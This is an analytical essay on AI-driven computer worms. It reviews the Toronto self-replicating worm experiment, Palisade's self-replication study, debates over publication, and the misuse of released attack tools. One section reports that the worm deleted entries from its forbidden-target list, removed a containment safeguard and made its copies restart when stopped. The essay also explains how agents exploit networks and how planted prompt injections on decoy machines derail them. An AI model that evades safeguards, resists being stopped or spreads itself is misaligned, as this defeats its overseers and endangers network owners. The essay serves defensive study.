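| Worm gains administrator control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
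| A new copy starts running | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The worm gained administrator control in 36% of its 954 attempts. Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate for exploitation "over all attempts", but that rate covers only the 785 attempts in which the worm had already identified the weakness.

Most failures came after the worm had correctly identified the weakness. In 288 of these 439 cases, it chose a suitable attack but carried it out incorrectly, such as by writing faulty code or using a tool with the wrong settings. In another 108, it could not find exactly where the flaw was. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these errors. The model they used came out in 2025, so a newer one of the same size would probably do better.

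The worm succeeded in only about a third of its attempts but still spread to most of the network, because it could try again. Fifteen runs on 33 machines gave it 495 targets, and it made an average of 1.93 attempts on each. Multiplying that average by the success rate gives the share of machines that ended up running a copy:

(954 ÷ 495) × (306 ÷ 954) = 306 ÷ 495 = 61.8%

Once the worm had taken over a machine, it could focus on the remaining ones. Several copies were usually running by then, and each could try a different approach. A failed attempt slowed the worm but did not end the attack, though it might have if somebody had been watching.

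The worm's success varied widely between machines, which the averages don't show. It took over one machine at the first attempt in all 15 runs. It took over the machine with WannaCry's flaw in eight runs, which required 30 attempts. On the machine with the Equifax flaw, it gained administrator control only once in 54 attempts. Incalmo, with a larger model and ready-made exploits, had completed a simulation of the Equifax breach in under an hour. The worm's small model therefore did poorly on famous, well-documented flaws and better on many less famous weaknesses.

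Results also varied between runs. Guan and colleagues illustrate the worm's spread with a "representative" run in which it compromised 27 machines, above the average of 23.1. Their diagram of another run shows only 12.

The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. A security team that noticed the attack on the first day would have had time to disconnect the affected machines, which is seldom possible with a conventional worm. Guan and colleagues warn that faster hardware and more efficient models will speed up the spread.

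### Small problems with the figures

Guan and colleagues also write that the worm "successfully exploited 73.8% of the network" on average. It exploited an average of 23.1 machines per run, which is 73.8% of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified, but 70% of all 33 machines in the network. The other headline figure, 61.8%, is correctly based on all 33 machines, of which an average of 20.4 ran a copy of the worm.

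One machine was set up wrongly in 10 of the 15 runs, so the worm could not have exploited it. Excluding it from those runs slightly raises the average share of machines exploited, to 71%, and the average share running a copy of the worm, to 63%.

The rows in the table of results for individual machines add up to 996 attempts and 337 successes, but the main figures are 954 and 346. The table also gives 14 successes in 17 attempts as 87.5%, when the correct figure is 82%. These discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion, and the paper was still under academic review. But outsiders can't work out what caused them, because the group has restricted access to the experimental data.

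### Flaws newer than the model

The worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) on three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026. The model's training had ended by then, so it could not have memorised those attacks.

For two of the three machines, the worm looked up a document containing publicly available exploit instructions. FakeCorp had no internet connection, so the researchers must have supplied the document. Rohlf had objected that the Illinois agent might have done something similar with older flaws. Guan and colleagues avoid that objection by reporting the lookup themselves. Their result still matters to defenders because adapting a published exploit to a particular machine used to take some skill.

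Guan and colleagues infer from this result that a worm could exploit new flaws within hours of their disclosure, before most organisations had installed a patch. This goes somewhat further than the experiment, because a worm on the internet would have to find reliable instructions by itself or receive them from its owner, and the group tested neither. That does not seem a large obstacle, though, for the many flaws whose exploits appear online within days.

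### Who supplied the processors

The paper's most striking claim is that the worm can keep running on stolen computing power. In principle, it installs its own copy of the model whenever it captures a machine with a suitable processor. The attacker then pays nothing for further infections, and defenders have no central server to shut down.

None of the 15 main runs tested this. The group had 30 graphics processors and wanted to run all the experiments at the same time, so it put the processors in a shared pool outside FakeCorp. Five machines in the network represented machines with powerful processors. When the worm captured one of them, it started extra copies but did not have to install the model.

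The group tested that step separately on the same five machines. The worm started with administrator passwords, so it did not have to break in. It installed the model, got it running and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8%. When it could use the shared model and only had to copy itself, it succeeded in 30 of 32. With so few attempts, the true rate for the full process could be between about 50% and 84%.

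Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster. They argue that it did not inflate the number of machines reached, since a copy that fails to install the model can fall back on one already running elsewhere. That argument is reasonable as long as another machine is still running the model and the copy can reach it. In the main runs, each copy passed its questions through the copies before it to the first machine, which contacted the pool. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have stopped every copy from reasoning. The main runs therefore can't show that the worm has no single point of failure, although it is designed to avoid one.

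The separate test makes it plausible that a worm could run on stolen processors. We still don't know whether it would find enough of them on a real network, or keep them after people noticed the extra load. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later paper on hidden threats in AI agents, describes the worm as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. That seems fair. The evidence for self-sufficiency is weaker than the evidence for adaptation but stronger than the evidence for covert operation.

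### Behaviour the researchers had not planned

Running a worm is risky even in a laboratory, whatever the researchers later publish. Guan and colleagues kept every copy inside virtual machines. The controls that cut the copies off from the internet ran on the host computers, which the worm could not reach. This precaution was justified, because the worm interfered with the safeguards it could reach.

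One safeguard was a list of machines the worm was forbidden to attack. At various points, the worm found the list and deleted the entry for the machine it was about to target. Another safeguard was meant to stop copies from starting outside the laboratory, but it also mistakenly blocked them on some machines inside. Several times, the worm traced the error to this safeguard and deleted it. In two runs it also set its copies to restart if somebody stopped them, and nobody had told it to do any of these things.

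In another run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found the file and spread rapidly. The researchers tried to stop every copy after about 80 hours but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. They left this run out of the main results. No copy escaped the laboratory in any of the experiments, though a later review found a minor gap in the firewall rules.

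These incidents weaken one of the group's precautions. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that make malware hard to remove, but the worm improvised one anyway. Omitting a feature from a conventional worm rules it out, but omitting it from an agent only makes the behaviour less likely.

### What the group released

The paper has an ethics statement before its introduction, written by Nicolas Papernot, the Toronto professor who supervised the project. Before publishing, the group sought guidance from several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. U of T Engineering News describes these as national science, security and defence bodies. Guan and colleagues say the discussions shaped their containment, access plans and choices about publication. They don't name the government bodies or report their advice, so readers cannot tell whether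 anyone recommended withholding more. A federal defence research agency was a partner in one of the grants that funded the work.

This was as close to coordinated disclosure as the group could get, because the worm exploited no new flaw for a software maker to fix.

The group also limited the worm by giving it no tools or instructions for hiding, and the prototype left traces that network monitoring could detect. These traces help identify this prototype, but Guan and colleagues point out on their website that somebody else's worm could try to avoid leaving them.

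| Material | Decision in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Success rates, types of failure and list of planted weaknesses | Publish |
| General design of the worm | Publish an outline |
| Containment methods | Publish a detailed account |
| Test network | Release as open source "upon publication" |
| Code, configuration and experimental data | Restrict, with a plan to let vetted researchers apply |
| Name of the model, the worm's tools and parts of its reasoning structure | Leave out of the paper |

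The restrictions on the harness probably do the most good. Guan and colleagues argue that the harness, more than the model, made the worm possible, and anyone copying the worm would have to recreate the harness. The published outline would help them a little, because it identifies the problems that small models have and describes in general terms how the group dealt with them. Turning it into a working worm would still take a lot of engineering.

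Withholding the model's name protects much less. Readers know that it is an open-weight model from 2025 and what hardware it needs, which narrows the choice considerably, and a capable attacker could try several. Without the name, defenders can't compare newer models with the one in the experiment to measure how much more dangerous they have become. Vetted researchers could presumably learn the name once they had access to the code.

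Publishing the containment methods was an easier decision. The methods are of little use to criminals, who don't want to contain a worm, and other laboratories can learn from the deleted safety check and the forgotten copy before they run similar tests.

### The case for publishing

The group's first reason was that people were making policy on the untested assumption that small open-weight models were too weak to matter. If the assumption was wrong, restricting powerful models such as Claude Mythos Preview would leave a gap, because safeguards run by AI companies cannot stop a worm that uses its own copy of a model.

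Guan and colleagues also thought that others, including criminals and state hackers, were probably working on the same idea. They conclude on their website that "not disclosing these findings would be unethical". According to U of T Engineering News, Papernot said he felt compelled to publish as early as possible so that researchers, policymakers and the public could protect themselves. The group added that, as a publicly funded university team, it owed its findings to the wider research community.

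The claim about rivals is plausible, but the group offered no public evidence for it. If criminals were close to building such a worm, they learned little from the paper, and defenders got a useful warning. Otherwise, learning that a small model was good enough may have encouraged some criminals to try. The group could not know which was true, so withholding the harness was a sensible way to limit the damage if it had guessed wrong.

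A duty to disclose the findings also doesn't settle how much of the method to disclose. The group could have published a one-page warning, but it published more so that other researchers would have enough evidence to judge whether the threat was real. The argument over the Illinois papers shows why this matters. The Toronto paper provides much better evidence than they did. It reports what went wrong at each stage and how often the worm broke into each machine, so a sceptic can see how much the worm's success depended on easy targets.

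Defenders had less to gain from the details, at least at first. The group advised installing updates, using strong passwords, requiring a second form of identification and dividing networks into sections so that an intruder cannot reach everything. Security teams already knew this advice. In September Papernot himself put more weight on old failings, telling an interviewer that AI was "exposing how weak our existing cybersecurity already is" and that investing in basic security would be easier than hoping for a sophisticated AI defence (Bresge, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). Whether security professionals learned anything new from the worm is a separate dispute.

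The university's publicity was less careful than the paper. U of T Engineering News announced that the worm could "seize control of an entire network" and that no single defence could stop it. But on average the worm took administrator control of 70% of an undefended network, and the group says on its own web page that even basic division of the network would substantially limit the worm's reach. Such publicity can persuade organisations to act, but it also draws criminals' attention to the idea and gives defenders a poor sense of which measures work.

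In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie called the work a "wake-up call". The article says he was familiar with the research but not directly involved. He is also a professor at the University of Toronto, and Guan and colleagues thank him for his comments on the manuscript. He may well be right, but his endorsement should count for less than one from someone without these ties.

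### Whether the promised access has opened

Most of the practical help for defenders was to come later. Other researchers could use the test network to try out ways of detecting or slowing an adaptive worm. Vetted access to the code would let them test those defences against the original worm and check the results.

iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university "has established" a vetting process. This was premature, because the group's own website still said in June that it was working with the university to set one up. No announcement seems to have followed, either that the process has opened or that the test network is available. The delay may not break any promise. The group undertook to release the network "upon publication", which may mean acceptance by a journal or conference, and it gave no date for the vetting process.

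Even a few months is a long time when models improve this quickly. An attacker can already use the published results to decide that a small model is worth trying, while a defender who wants to test a countermeasure has to build a network and a worm. The list of planted weaknesses makes it easier to build a similar network, but a substitute worm would need its own harness. Another group that built such a worm would also have to decide whether to publish it.

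Bresge records Papernot complaining in the September interview that the public has to rely on "trust instead of proof" when AI companies describe their systems. Independent researchers are in much the same position with his worm. They can check the arithmetic and question the test conditions, but they cannot rerun the experiment until the group gives an outsider access.

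## Whether the Toronto result was already obvious

Some readers saw no need to rerun the experiment because they had never doubted its result. In June 2026, programmers argued about the paper on an online forum, and two of them stated the opposing positions unusually clearly. Both were anonymous, so nobody can check their claims about their own experience, but their reasoning can still be tested.

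One person defended the study as proactive security, arguing that defenders have to see how a system breaks before they can work out how to protect it. They said that if researchers didn't find out, somebody else would do so in secret, and everyone would then be looking for a defence while the damage was happening.

The other commenter also believed in proactive security but thought some threats were so obviously possible that they needed no proof of concept. This commenter wrote that practitioners were already using language models to install other models and probe their own networks for weaknesses, with little more than a few prompts and some reference documents. A proper experiment, in the commenter's view, would have attacked two identical networks, one undefended and one guarded by a defending agent. The commenter compared what the Toronto group did to throwing a flare onto a dry field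 and watching it burn, and thought the group had published what was obvious and dangerous and left out anything useful.

The critic was partly right, but the complaints about novelty, danger and method need separate answers.

### Palisade's experiment, a month earlier

An earlier, similar demonstration is better evidence than the critic's word that part of the result was not new. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) on 7 May, 26 days before the Toronto paper appeared. The researchers tested whether a model could break into another machine, copy itself there and start a replica able to do the same.

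The target was a website with one easy weakness and no defences. It stored a password that gave access to the whole machine, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare on real websites. Air and colleagues gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and copy itself. The agent had to find the weakness, get the password, transfer the model's files (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model) and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a query.

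The open-weight models came from the Qwen family. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own files, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs.

| Model | Runs | Took administrator control | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (two graphics processors) | 47 | 64% | 19% |
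| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (one) | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (one) | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (one) | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |

The Claude models broke in easily. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but got a copy working in only two of 36 runs, so nearly all the progress since then has been in moving and starting the model. The Toronto worm, by contrast, faced much more varied targets and failed most of its break-ins. Its copying, done mostly by ordinary software, usually worked.

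The 81% for Opus 4.6 attracted the most attention, but it measures how often one model could install another. The highest rate at which a model copied itself was 33%. That figure comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could be from about 22% to 47%.

Air and colleagues also tried a longer chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine, and it spread through the other three in 2 hours 41 minutes without further help, using a different weakness each time. If each step had a one-in-three chance, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so the run shows that such a chain can succeed, but not that it usually would. Each copy had the next target's address in advance, and every target had a processor powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines and breaking into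 them would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

Unlike the Toronto group, Palisade released its code, prompts, set-up scripts and run records, so outsiders can check the results and repeat the tests with newer models. Criminals can use the code too, though Palisade built it for easy targets at known addresses.

Outside experts thought the techniques were familiar. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agent had carried out "fairly standard" intrusion tasks. He added that copying a full language model across a network is much harder than copying a small worm. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who heads innovation at HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached" and said the new part was the rate of improvement.

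The publicity was more dramatic. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, led with a quotation about nobody being able to shut down a rogue AI. But Palisade had told its agents to replicate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that the experiment tested whether models could copy themselves, not whether they were inclined to. Palisade also built a public simulator of what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world, but tests on such easy targets cannot establish that they would.

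Palisade's work weakens the Toronto group's claim to be first. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously demonstrated generated reasoning, self-replication and self-sustaining computing power together, but Palisade had, on easier targets. Palisade's evidence is also better in one respect, because its agents broke into a machine and installed the model there in a single run. The Toronto group tested those steps separately and supplied the passwords for the installation.

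But Palisade's agents each attacked one machine with one weakness, so they did not have to explore a network. The Toronto worm had to explore a network of 33 machines on its own, most of which could not run the model, and it still spread to about 62% of them. That exploration was the new part of the Toronto result, and it matters because an intruder on a company network rarely has a list of suitable targets.

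The timing also provides public evidence, which the Toronto paper lacked, that others were working on the same idea. The Toronto group can hardly have built its worm and completed week-long tests in the 26 days after Palisade published. If two groups developed the idea independently, a third may well have done so without publishing. This strengthens the case for a warning, but it also means that the Toronto paper's warning was not the first.

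### What people believed beforehand

The critic is right that an AI worm was already known to be possible in principle, but this is a much weaker claim than that one works this often with a model this small. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, said security experts were not surprised that AI could tailor attacks. Incalmo and ARTEMIS had already attacked whole networks. The Hacker News, a security news site, also pointed to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

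All of those attacks used large closed models, at least in their successful runs. According to The Star, many experts had assumed that freely available models were too weak to drive a worm.

Guan and colleagues set out to test that assumption. They cite several evaluations as evidence that small models had been dismissed, though some support this less directly than others. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested five advanced models on 201 tasks involved in self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. They scored the tasks separately and never asked a model to complete the whole sequence. Evaluations like this provided little direct evidence about small models, but if advanced models struggled, it was reasonable to expect smaller ones to do worse.

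A 2025 risk assessment by Chen and colleagues put all 17 models it covered in the "green zone" for cyberattacks, because none had completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences. Guan and colleagues say their results challenge that assessment. But FakeCorp didn't have state-of-the-art defences, so a model could take over most of it and still belong in the green zone.

Two other studies, however, had already given readers reason to doubt that open-weight models were harmless. In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could copy itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a 2024 master's thesis at Cambridge, Heckel found that the best downloadable models matched a leading closed one at simple attacks on known vulnerabilities, although at least some of those downloadable models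 were far too large for a single processor.

Many people, but not all, believed that small models were too weak, and that disagreement is a good reason to run a test. The critic's experience doesn't show that the result was obvious, because having a model install software on machines you control is much easier than having a small one break into machines you don't.

Specialists have also misjudged how fast such abilities would arrive. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed small groups of security experts and skilled forecasters from July 2025 to January 2026. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop "elite exploits", which they define as exploits that break into widely used software without the user doing anything and give the attacker high privileges. The median expert said 2031 and the median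 forecaster 2029. By the time they published, Claude Mythos had made both dates look too late. The Toronto worm did not need exploits of that kind, so the survey doesn't show what people thought about small models. But it is a reason to check the claim that "everyone knew" against what people wrote beforehand.

Reactions after publication are weaker evidence. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, called the worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, reported that a computer engineering professor wasn't surprised by Anthropic's October warning that AI could soon spread itself through smart home devices. But two groups had published working demonstrations by then, which made the warning much less surprising.

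The outside experts who commented in June were less dismissive than the critic, even when they doubted that the worm was an immediate danger. Michael Agee, who had called FakeCorp "target-rich", told Live Science that the paper showed the approach was possible, but not that it would work reliably on a company network with even minimal defences. He still thought it important that an agent could adapt to different targets. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, told The Star's original reporters that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy" and can set off alarms, but he expected them to improve.

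Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, agreed with part of the objection that the result was obvious, but still approved of the study. He told Live Science that it was "technically correct and emotionally misleading" to say the worm could target almost any device, since any connected device with vulnerable software had been at risk for decades. But he also said that the researchers were "performing precisely what academia should perform" by studying a real threat under controlled conditions before criminals built it. These views are compatible because knowing which devices are at risk doesn't establish what a small model could do to them, which is what the study measured.

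The same distinction applies to the group's claim that cheap AI attacks make every connected machine a target. Papernot explained in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that a human attacker would not spend time on a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop in a basement, but an autonomous worm might use either to reach something more valuable. That is a change from human attackers, but conventional worms have always spread to machines regardless of their value. One of Schneier's readers objected that every machine had always been a potential target, but added that mentioning AI might at least make people take notice.

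Attackers were also already known to move quickly. One of the recent flaws on FakeCorp became public on 8 April 2026, and The Hacker News reports that the security company Sysdig saw somebody exploiting it less than ten hours later. Defenders could already learn from such cases that they might have only hours to install a patch. The new finding was that a small model could use instructions published after its training, which makes such speed available to attackers with less skill.

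### How something obvious could be dangerous to publish

If everyone already knows how to build such a worm, attackers learn nothing from a paper about it. The critic's charges that the work was obvious and that publishing it was dangerous are therefore hard to reconcile. Both can be true only if the danger comes from something other than the fact that the worm works.

The result's novelty could come from the method. People may expect small models to drive worms without knowing how to make one do it. Guan and colleagues report that the simplest design, in which the model gets one set of instructions and can run any command, failed quickly. They had to build a much more elaborate harness. They withheld much of that harness and published their containment methods, so it is inaccurate to say they published only the dangerous part.

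The critic might answer that the harness was never much use, because a few prompts are enough. Palisade's results partly support this. Its open-weight models ran in general-purpose harnesses that nobody had tuned for the task, and the best model still succeeded in a third of its runs. But the models faced one easy target at a time. The Toronto harness would probably help an attacker against a varied network, which makes withholding it sensible and the critic's account of the work too simple.

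Publicity can also be dangerous even when every fact in it is old, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. The University of Toronto's headline, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, may have attracted criminals as well as careless managers, and nobody has measured which group responded more. The university could have kept most of the benefit by making a narrower claim, for example that a small free model had spread through most of a badly protected test network. Managers would also have learned from that claim what to fix.

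Running the experiment poses a separate danger from publishing it, and the critic's image of a flare on a dry field fits that danger better. A worm that escapes from a laboratory does the same damage whether or not the experiment's result was predictable, so confirming a predictable result is a poor reason to run the experiment. The Toronto group forgot to stop one copy, which shows how easily a mistake can happen.

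In early 2026 people disagreed about what small models could do, so the test was worth running under strict containment. A group that repeated it now with another small model and another undefended network would take a similar risk and learn much less. The objection that the result was already obvious is therefore stronger against the next demonstration than against this one, unless the next group tests something new.

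### Whether a scripted worm would have done as well

Another forum participant asked why the worm needed a language model. A conventional program could try every known attack on each machine it reached, and it might do just as well on a network full of known weaknesses.

Guan and colleagues accept that a conventional worm can carry a large library of attacks, and that software such as Metasploit can run many of them automatically. They argue that a scripted worm cannot interpret ambiguous clues or devise a new plan from what it finds, and that building one that works on many different machines would take a lot of engineering. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since their main runs had no scripted worm for comparison.

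Some of their results do bear on the question. FakeCorp contained catalogued flaws, for which standard attacks often exist, and general weaknesses such as careless settings or mistakes in a company's own web application. A scripted worm should find general weaknesses much harder, because they differ from one machine to the next. The AI worm handled both about equally well:

| | Catalogued flaws | General weaknesses |
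|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 80% | 83% |
| Worm exploited it | 52% | 55% |

These figures average the rates for individual machines, so that difficult machines don't count for more because the worm attacked them many times. The worm also did about as well on catalogued flaws that have no standard attack software as on those that do, so it was doing more than choosing among ready-made attacks.

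The AI worm struggled, however, with famous flaws such as those behind WannaCry and the Equifax breach, and a script would almost certainly have done better on them. Eleven of FakeCorp's planted flaws came from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. A worm with a reliable attack for each of them and a list of default passwords might have captured a good part of the network within hours instead of days.

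Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the model contributed. If a scripted worm had stopped at a quarter of the machines, the model would account for most of the further spread, but if it had reached 60%, the model would look like a slow and expensive way to do what older methods already could. The AI worm's success on general weaknesses makes the lower figure more likely, though some of those weaknesses, such as default passwords, are easy to script.

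A fair test would need a network that neither worm's designer had seen. Otherwise, the scripted worm's designer could include an attack for every planted weakness. The Toronto group built both its worm and its network, so an independent network would also test the AI worm better.

The test should also count the alarms a worm sets off. Someone in the forum discussion replied that protective software would notice a worm that tried every known attack. That is a good point about real companies, but FakeCorp had no such software, so being noisy would not have hindered a worm there. Agee told Live Science that even basic monitoring could also flag some of the AI worm's scanning and repeated attempts.

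WannaCry gives the critic some further support, because it spread worldwide with a fixed attack. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another worm of that kind is obtaining an elite exploit. The experts they surveyed broadly agreed that this is much harder than the rest of the work, often at least ten times harder. An attacker who has such an exploit gains little from a small model that takes days to work through an office network. The Toronto worm matters more for attackers who don't have one, because it spread through ordinary weaknesses that many organisations never fix. It would probably spread more slowly and less widely than WannaCry, but a single patch would not stop it.

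### Testing an attack against a defence

The critic went too far in saying that only a comparison of attackers and defenders would have been research. When people disagree about whether something works, measuring how often it works is research, even if the test includes no defender. But a comparison would have taught defenders more, which is the strongest part of the objection.

Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks. This very likely works, since a worm cannot attack machines it cannot contact, but their study lacks a figure for how much it would help. In all 15 runs, they let every machine contact every other.

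They could have divided the network in some of those runs. The paper reports that 20.4 ± 3.2 machines ended up running a copy. If 3.2 is a standard deviation, eight runs on the open network and seven on a divided one would probably have been enough to detect a drop of five machines. The estimate for the open network would have been a little less precise, but security teams would have learned how well dividing a network, a familiar precaution, works against this new kind of attacker.

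Papernot answered in eNCA that researchers have to understand a threat before they can develop countermeasures. He added that they could move faster if companies had to report security incidents, because researchers would then have to do less of that work themselves. His first point is a good reason to build the attack before developing defences, but less clearly a reason to publish it before then. Still, waiting for results on defence would have delayed the warning, and Palisade's paper suggests that the group had little time to spare.

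Heckel did both in a 2024 master's thesis. He first tested his attacking agents on ordinary practice machines. He then added decoy machines, which exist only to attract intruders, and planted text on them addressed to the attacker's language model. An agent reads whatever its tools return and can mistake such text for instructions. The planted text was effective at defeating the agents, and Heckel argues that it could even turn an agent against the attacker's own computer.

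Nobody would have learned this just from knowing that agents can attack networks. The defence exploits a weakness that a scripted worm does not have, so it gives security teams something to add to the usual advice about patches and passwords. But Heckel could not have tested it without an attacking agent, which supports the forum's defender of proactive security as much as it supports the critic. The result is also two years old, and newer models may be harder to fool. An attacker who reads the thesis can also prepare for the trick.

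Later evaluations have varied the target's protection without adding an active defender. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to breach the fully hardened targets, which suggested that hardening works, but within three months the same model had broken through AISI's hardened network. The two tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other, but a company that relied on the first would have been too confident. Researchers need to repeat comparisons of attack and defence with new models, just as they do attack demonstrations.

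The experiment the critic wanted would also be harder to design than it sounds, because the attacker and defender have different jobs even if both get the same model, computing power and time. The attacker needs one way in, while the defender has to watch every machine and keep the company's services running. A defending agent that shut down the whole network would stop the worm but cost the company a week's business. Researchers would therefore have to count interrupted services and false alarms as well as captured machines.

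Two networks would not be enough either. If the network with a defending agent did better than the undefended one, readers still wouldn't know whether the agent had done more than ordinary precautions could. A more useful design would attack four versions of the same network:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Open and undefended, like FakeCorp | How far the worm spreads with nothing to stop it |
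| Divided into sections | What a basic precaution is worth |
| Divided, with ordinary monitoring and people who respond | Whether standard practice is enough |
| Divided, with a defending agent as well | Whether AI adds anything for the defender |

Running a scripted worm on the same four networks would answer the other participant's question with little extra work. The results would be worth publishing whatever they showed, because defenders could use them to decide what to buy. They would help criminals less than a working harness would, although criminals could also use them to see which defences to avoid.

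An experiment like this needs an attacker that other people can run. Palisade's code is public, so anyone could start by putting defences around its four easy websites, but the results would reveal little about a varied company network. The Toronto worm would be a much better attacker to test against. Outsiders would need it to run the test the critic asked for, but the same critic thought it too dangerous to publish.

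## What became of published attack tools and prototypes

By late 2026, some attack agents had been free to download for months, so people debating whether to release such agents no longer had to guess what criminals would do with them. Most of the evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. The earliest well-known case was later found not to be a crime.

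### A research prototype reported as malware

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for them. ESET (2025) named the program PromptLock and said it used a freely available language model to decide whether to steal or encrypt data.

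Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, and his colleagues had built the program for a study called *Ransomware 3.0*, to show that language models could carry out a complete attack by themselves. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files for malware. Security companies search these uploads for new threats, and ESET found the prototype there. ESET learned of the prototype's academic origin two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET dated its written correction 3 September, a week after the announcement.

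ESET was less wrong than the headlines suggested, because it had called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start, though it did not know who had made it. In its correction, ESET (2025) maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That may be true of the program, but it is misleading about crime. The program had no known victims and, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, does not work outside a laboratory.

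Nobody seems to have estimated how much harm the mistake did. Analysts presumably spent time preparing for a program that no criminal was using, and news sites had to correct their stories. The damage to the public evidence about criminals' use of AI may have mattered more. Researchers often justify demonstrations by saying that criminals are already building the same thing, and for a week the best-known example of criminal AI ransomware was a researcher's demonstration.

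A note in the file giving the university's name and phone number would probably have prevented most of this. Criminals could copy such a note to make their own malware look harmless, but an analyst could check it with one call. Uploading the file to VirusTotal was also a form of publication, because paying customers can download files that others submit.

There is no evidence that attackers copied the prototype. A later report by Google's threat analysts mentioned it alongside malware that attackers had actually used, and NYU Tandon, in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, took this as confirmation that attackers were now creating similar programs. But attackers could have developed those programs independently, and Raz had warned that they were probably already working on the idea. They also had easier ways to get help. Infosecurity Magazine, in the same story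 that it later corrected, described a criminal who had used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware.

### HexStrike AI and Villager

HexStrike AI is a free program that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools. It was intended for authorised mock attacks, but in early September 2025 Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* reported that people on criminal forums were trying to use it within hours of its release. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, they were discussing three flaws in a Citrix product that had become public the week before.

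Forum posts are better evidence that criminals are interested in a tool than that it works for them. Check Point first reported the time saved by HexStrike AI as something the criminals claimed. But in a later summary, Check Point Research dropped that qualification and said that the tool was "reducing exploitation time from days to minutes". Nobody had measured the saving, and people on criminal forums have reasons to boast, especially if they are selling something.

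The evidence about Villager is weaker still. A Chinese group called Cyberspike released this AI penetration-testing tool in July 2025 through the main public library of Python software. In September, the security company Straiker reported about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that criminals might adopt the tool. Download counts include downloads by students, researchers and websites that automatically copy the whole library, so they can't show whether an attacker ever used Villager.

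Neither case shows that releasing a tool led to a break-in that would not otherwise have happened. But the HexStrike AI case shows how little time defenders have between a tool's release and the first attempts to misuse it, so a developer who plans to reconsider a release if misuse appears would have to do so the same day.

### Artex

Artex, a harness that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026, provides much stronger evidence that a release can help attackers. A user connects a language model and describes a goal in ordinary words, and Artex creates agents that divide up the work, from exploring the target to copying its data. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese, said it was meant for security testing.

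Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) dates Artex's release to August, while ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates it to July. The FBI traces malicious use back to at least August, so by either account attackers started using the tool within a few weeks of its release.

The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted at least nine banks. In another case, attackers compromised a backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than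 three hours after choosing a target.

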